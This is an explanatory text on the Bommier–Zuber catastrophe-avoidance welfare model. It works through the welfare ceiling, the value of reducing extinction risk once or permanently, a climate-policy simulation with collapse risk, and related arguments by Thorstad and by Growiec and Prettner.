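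Even without a critical level, some lives might be bad enough to have negative utility. A positive ε then has the opposite effect on discounting. If ε is 0.1 and every generation has a utility of −1, the first generation reduces total welfare by 1, the second by 1.1 and the third by 1.21. The index of catastrophe avoidance is negative, as it is for a planner who favours risk equity, so the discount rate again falls below the extinction risk. If the index is too far below zero, expected welfare is infinitely negative and the planner can no longer compare policies.

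## What does the model imply about preventing extinction and the value of a long future?

When ε is positive, total welfare in the Bommier–Zuber model is always below 1/ε. The welfare function subtracts a product of positive terms from 1 and divides the result by ε. Each further generation with a life worth living makes the product smaller, but it stays above zero. A utilitarian total has no such ceiling, because a history twice as long at the same standard of living is worth twice as much.

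The ceiling matters for a well-known argument about extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and judged the second many times worse. Some of his followers conclude that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value, because so many future lives depend on it. David Thorstad calls this the astronomical value thesis in *High risk, low reward*.

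If the extinction risk is so small that a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year comes almost wholly from catastrophe avoidance, the ceiling equals the value a utilitarian would assign to about 67 years at the present standard of living. After 250 years of constant welfare, the total reaches about 98 per cent of the ceiling, and the next billion years can add only the remaining 2 per cent. Greater prosperity makes the total approach the ceiling sooner but does not raise the ceiling.

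If a new generation arrives every 25 years instead of every year, the same yearly rate requires an index of about 0.31 per generation. The present generation then provides 31 per cent of the highest possible total, and all later generations together, however many there are, can be worth at most 2.2 times as much as the present one.

This planner would also be very cautious about risking extinction. The planner would choose a guaranteed 250 years followed by extinction over a future of unlimited length if the latter carried a risk of immediate extinction above about 2.3 per cent. A utilitarian would give up the guaranteed 250 years for a 0.1 per cent chance of a million years, with immediate extinction otherwise. Some philosophers regard staking everything on a tiny chance of an enormous gain as fanatical. The ceiling prevents this, but only by making further generations almost worthless once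 history has lasted a few centuries.

A planner could also value additional people less without putting such a low ceiling on total value. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) multiplies average welfare by total population raised to a power β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a history with 100 times as many people at the same average welfare is worth 10 times as much, and the total has no upper limit. In the paper's climate simulations, a stronger preference for large populations usually favoured the most ambitious policy, and extinction risk affected the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage did.

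### Paying for a year of lower risk

Bommier and colleagues find that a planner with a positive ε would do more to prevent extinction than the little that the ceiling seems to imply. They ask how much current consumption the planner would give up per unit of reduction in the current risk of collapse, and call this the social value of catastrophic risk reduction. It resembles the value of a statistical life, economists' measure of how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death.

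The planner compares what extinction would destroy with what must be given up to make it less likely. Suppose consumption and the extinction risk μ are constant, so the discount rate ρ is μ + εu. Expected welfare from now on is then u/ρ, and extinction would destroy all of it. A planner who adds up utilities and has a pure time preference of θ would lose u/(μ + θ), the same amount if both planners have the same discount rate.

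The two planners value extra consumption differently. Let u′ be the utility that one more unit of consumption gives the people who consume it. The planner with pure time preference values a unit consumed today at u′. In the Bommier–Zuber model, a rise in today's utility also lowers the weight on all later welfare, which reduces the unit's value by εu′ × u/ρ, to u′(1 − εu/ρ), or u′μ/ρ.

Dividing the loss from extinction by the value of consumption gives:

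- with catastrophe avoidance, u/(u′μ)
- with pure time preference, u/(u′(μ + θ))

The first is 1 + θ/μ times the second when the discount rates are equal. If the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent a year and both planners discount at 1.5 per cent, θ is 1.4 per cent and the ratio is 15. If the risk is constant, the two planners would agree on how much to save for later generations, but one would pay 15 times as much as the other to make extinction slightly less likely this year.

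The planner who wants to avoid catastrophe is even willing to pay as much to prevent extinction as a utilitarian with no pure time preference, whose discount rate is only 0.1 per cent. For the utilitarian, extinction destroys an expected 1,000 years of welfare. Catastrophe avoidance cuts this loss to a fifteenth, the equivalent of 67 years. But it cuts the value of extra consumption by the same factor, because the planner expects a long history in which one generation's gain barely raises the total, so the amount the planner will pay stays the same.

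The ceiling therefore limits the welfare survival can add, but not the consumption the planner would give up for it, because u/(u′μ) grows without limit as μ approaches zero. The result does not require a positive ε, since ε has dropped out of the formula. A planner who favours risk equity would give up the same amount of consumption, provided that expected welfare is finite. Someone who rejects catastrophe avoidance as an ethical principle can still accept this value for a one-off reduction in risk.

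### A permanent reduction

A treaty or a new technology might reduce extinction risk permanently. Bommier and colleagues do not give a formula for the value of this, but one follows from the same expressions. A permanent change in μ alters expected welfare, u/ρ, by u/ρ² per unit. Dividing by the value of current consumption gives u/(u′μρ) for the planner with catastrophe avoidance. The corresponding values are u/(u′μ²) for the utilitarian without pure time preference and u/(u′ρ²) for the planner with pure time preference.

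The table applies these formulas to a policy that removes one hundredth of an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. It expresses the policy's value as an amount of time at the present level of welfare. "One year" means an amount of consumption equal to u/u′, which would be worth as much as a year's welfare if every extra unit were worth as much as the first.

| Planner | Discount rate | Reduction lasting one year | Permanent reduction |
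|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, no pure time preference | 0.1 per cent | 3.7 days | 10 years |
| Catastrophe avoidance, index of 1.4 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 3.7 days | 8 months |
| Pure time preference of 1.4 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 6 hours | 16 days |

A planner with catastrophe avoidance values a permanent reduction in extinction risk a fifteenth as much as the utilitarian does, but 15 times as much as the planner with pure time preference. Most of the extra survival from a permanent reduction lies in later centuries, when the total is already close to the ceiling. Even in a much safer world, permanently reducing the remaining risk by one hundredth would be worth at most about 8.6 months to the planner with an index of 1.4 per cent. For the utilitarian, its value would keep growing as the risk fell.

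### Climate policy with a risk of collapse

Bommier and colleagues tested how much the welfare function matters in a simulation of climate policy. In their model, production emits greenhouse gases, and the risk of an irreversible collapse rises with the amount in the atmosphere. The planner can reduce emissions by using cleaner but more expensive technology or by accumulating less capital. The gases cause no other damage, so the planner limits them only to avoid collapse.

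They compared a planner with a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent a year, the figure in Nordhaus's climate model DICE, with a planner who has none but wants to avoid catastrophe. They chose ε so that both would reach the same long-run interest rate if pollution posed no danger. The two planners then chose almost identical paths for consumption and capital, and responded almost identically to a 5 per cent rise in productivity.

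The simulation assumes a background risk of collapse of 1 in 100,000 a year, plus a risk from pollution. Tripling the stock of greenhouse gases adds an annual risk of 0.01 per cent in the low-risk case and 1 per cent in the high-risk case. Collapse in the main simulation is a fall in annual consumption per person from about $6,500 to $1,000, rather than extinction, and people cannot reverse it or prepare for it.

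| | Planner with pure time preference | Planner with catastrophe avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Never adopts cleaner technology; pollution stays close to its level without any policy | Adopts cleaner technology after 15 periods; greenhouse gases never reach twice their pre-industrial level |
| High risk | Adopts cleaner technology later and to a much smaller extent; the annual risk from pollution is about 0.02 per cent by 2100 | Immediately gives up about 40 per cent of output to cut emissions; the annual risk from pollution falls below 0.001 per cent |

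The planner with pure time preference chooses nearly the same plan in the high-risk case as the planner with catastrophe avoidance chooses in the low-risk case. So changing the welfare function has about the same effect as multiplying the risk from pollution by 100. The formula for constant risk suggests why the effect is so large. With θ at 1.5 per cent and μ at 0.001 per cent, reducing the risk is worth 1,501 times as much to the planner with catastrophe avoidance as to the planner with pure time preference. If pollution raises the total risk to 0.011 per cent, the ratio is still 137.

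The hundredfold comparison appears in the summary of the 2014 working paper but not in the abstract of the version published in 2015, where Bommier and colleagues again report a much higher value of risk reduction and a stricter climate policy. The figure is best read as the result of one set of assumptions, since the planners' response also depends strongly on how bad the collapse is. When post-collapse consumption falls to $10 a year, a level associated with human extinction in the 2014 paper, both planners cut emissions much more.

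The disagreement almost disappears when θ is 0.1 per cent, the rate in the Stern Review, and ε is adjusted to match. The planner with pure time preference then cuts emissions much more, while the other planner's policy hardly changes. Bommier and colleagues attribute this to the two models becoming identical as θ and ε approach zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because even a θ of 0.1 per cent is 100 times the background risk, which would make the two planners' values of risk reduction differ by a factor of 101. Both planners may already cut pollution so far that further cuts would achieve little.

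The effect is also smaller when the catastrophe leaves most of the economy intact. In *Optimal climate policy under tipping risk and temporal risk aversion*, Fillon, Guivarch and Taconet (2023) studied a climate tipping point that permanently lowers productivity. If crossing it raises climate damage by 10 per cent, risk aversion about total welfare over time increases the social cost of carbon (the estimated harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide) by 30 per cent. This increase grows sharply with the damage the tipping point would cause.

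### When the danger is greater

The formula u/(u′μ) implies that a given reduction in extinction risk is less valuable when the background risk is higher, because surviving this year matters less if a later disaster will probably end the world soon anyway. If the extinction risk were 1 per cent a year instead of 0.1 per cent, cutting it by 0.001 percentage points for one year would be worth a tenth as much.

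Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar conclusion by studying impatience. Their model separates the risk that an individual dies from the risk that humanity goes extinct. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can offset individual deaths by having children, so in a population of constant size only the risk of extinction makes them discount the future. If they come to believe this risk is higher, perhaps because of climate change or advanced AI, they become more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing extinction. The one exception Growiec and Prettner allow is that people may support a measure if they believe it will itself lower the risk.

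That exception covers the measures whose value is in question. The paradox also depends on whether a given effort reduces risk by a fixed fraction or by a fixed number of percentage points. Thorstad shows this with a simple utilitarian model in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, or four centuries' worth if r is 20 per cent. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the risk is. Halving it from 20 to 10 per cent is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, and removing it entirely is worth one century's value. But if the effort removes a fixed number of percentage points, the benefit is inversely proportional to r, so it is a hundred times greater at a risk of 0.2 per cent than at 20 per cent.

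The same distinction between one-year and permanent reductions applies in the Bommier–Zuber model. Reducing a constant risk by a fraction f for one year is worth f × u/u′ however high the risk is, but a permanent reduction by the same fraction is worth less when the risk is higher. If the risk rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the value of permanently removing one hundredth of it falls from 10 years to 1 year for the utilitarian, and from 8 to 5 months for the planner with an index of 1.4 per cent.

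Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is likely should doubt the astronomical value thesis. He considers several ways to rescue the thesis, such as assuming that the world will become more valuable over time. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 5 million times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.02 per cent per century, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20 per cent.

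Thorstad thinks the most promising defence of the thesis is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation may pass through a "time of perils" between acquiring the technology to destroy itself and learning to control that technology. If humanity survives this period and the risk then becomes very low, preventing extinction now could secure an extremely long future. Thorstad argues that the evidence for such a fall in risk is weak. But constant risk is also a strong assumption. Some dangers arise only once, such as the introduction of a particular technology, and if the level of risk is unknown, each century survived is evidence that it is low.

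For the Bommier–Zuber planner, though, a safe future adds much less than for a utilitarian. The 2014 paper's general formula for the value of catastrophic risk reduction is U/(u′(1 − εU)), where U is the expected welfare still to come. The next table uses this formula to value removing one hundredth of this year's risk. The risk is 0.1 per cent a year for the next century in every row, and the index of catastrophe avoidance starts at 1.4 per cent.

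| What happens after a century | Utilitarian, no pure time preference | Catastrophe avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |
| Each year's welfare doubles | 7 days | 4.1 days |
| The risk falls to a tenth | 33 days | 4.6 days |
| The risk disappears | No limit | 4.8 days |
| The risk rises tenfold | 0.7 days | 1.5 days |

The equality between the two planners therefore holds only if risk and welfare stay constant. If the risk is going to disappear, the ceiling limits the value of acting now to about 1.3 times what it would be under constant risk. If the risk is going to rise, the planner with catastrophe avoidance gives up more than the utilitarian to reduce it.

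Later risks also change today's discount rate. When the risk is not constant, the rate is

ρ = μ/(1 − εU)

where μ is the current risk. In the example, the rate is 1.5 per cent if nothing changes, but 1.9 per cent if the risk will fall to a tenth after a century and 0.7 per cent if it will rise tenfold. Expecting more danger later thus makes this planner more patient, in contrast to the effect of a higher risk in every period. The reason is again that extra consumption adds most in histories that end early. If the world will soon be safe, anyone who lives to see that time can expect a long history, so the planner has less reason to save for them. If it will become more dangerous, history may end soon after they receive the benefit.
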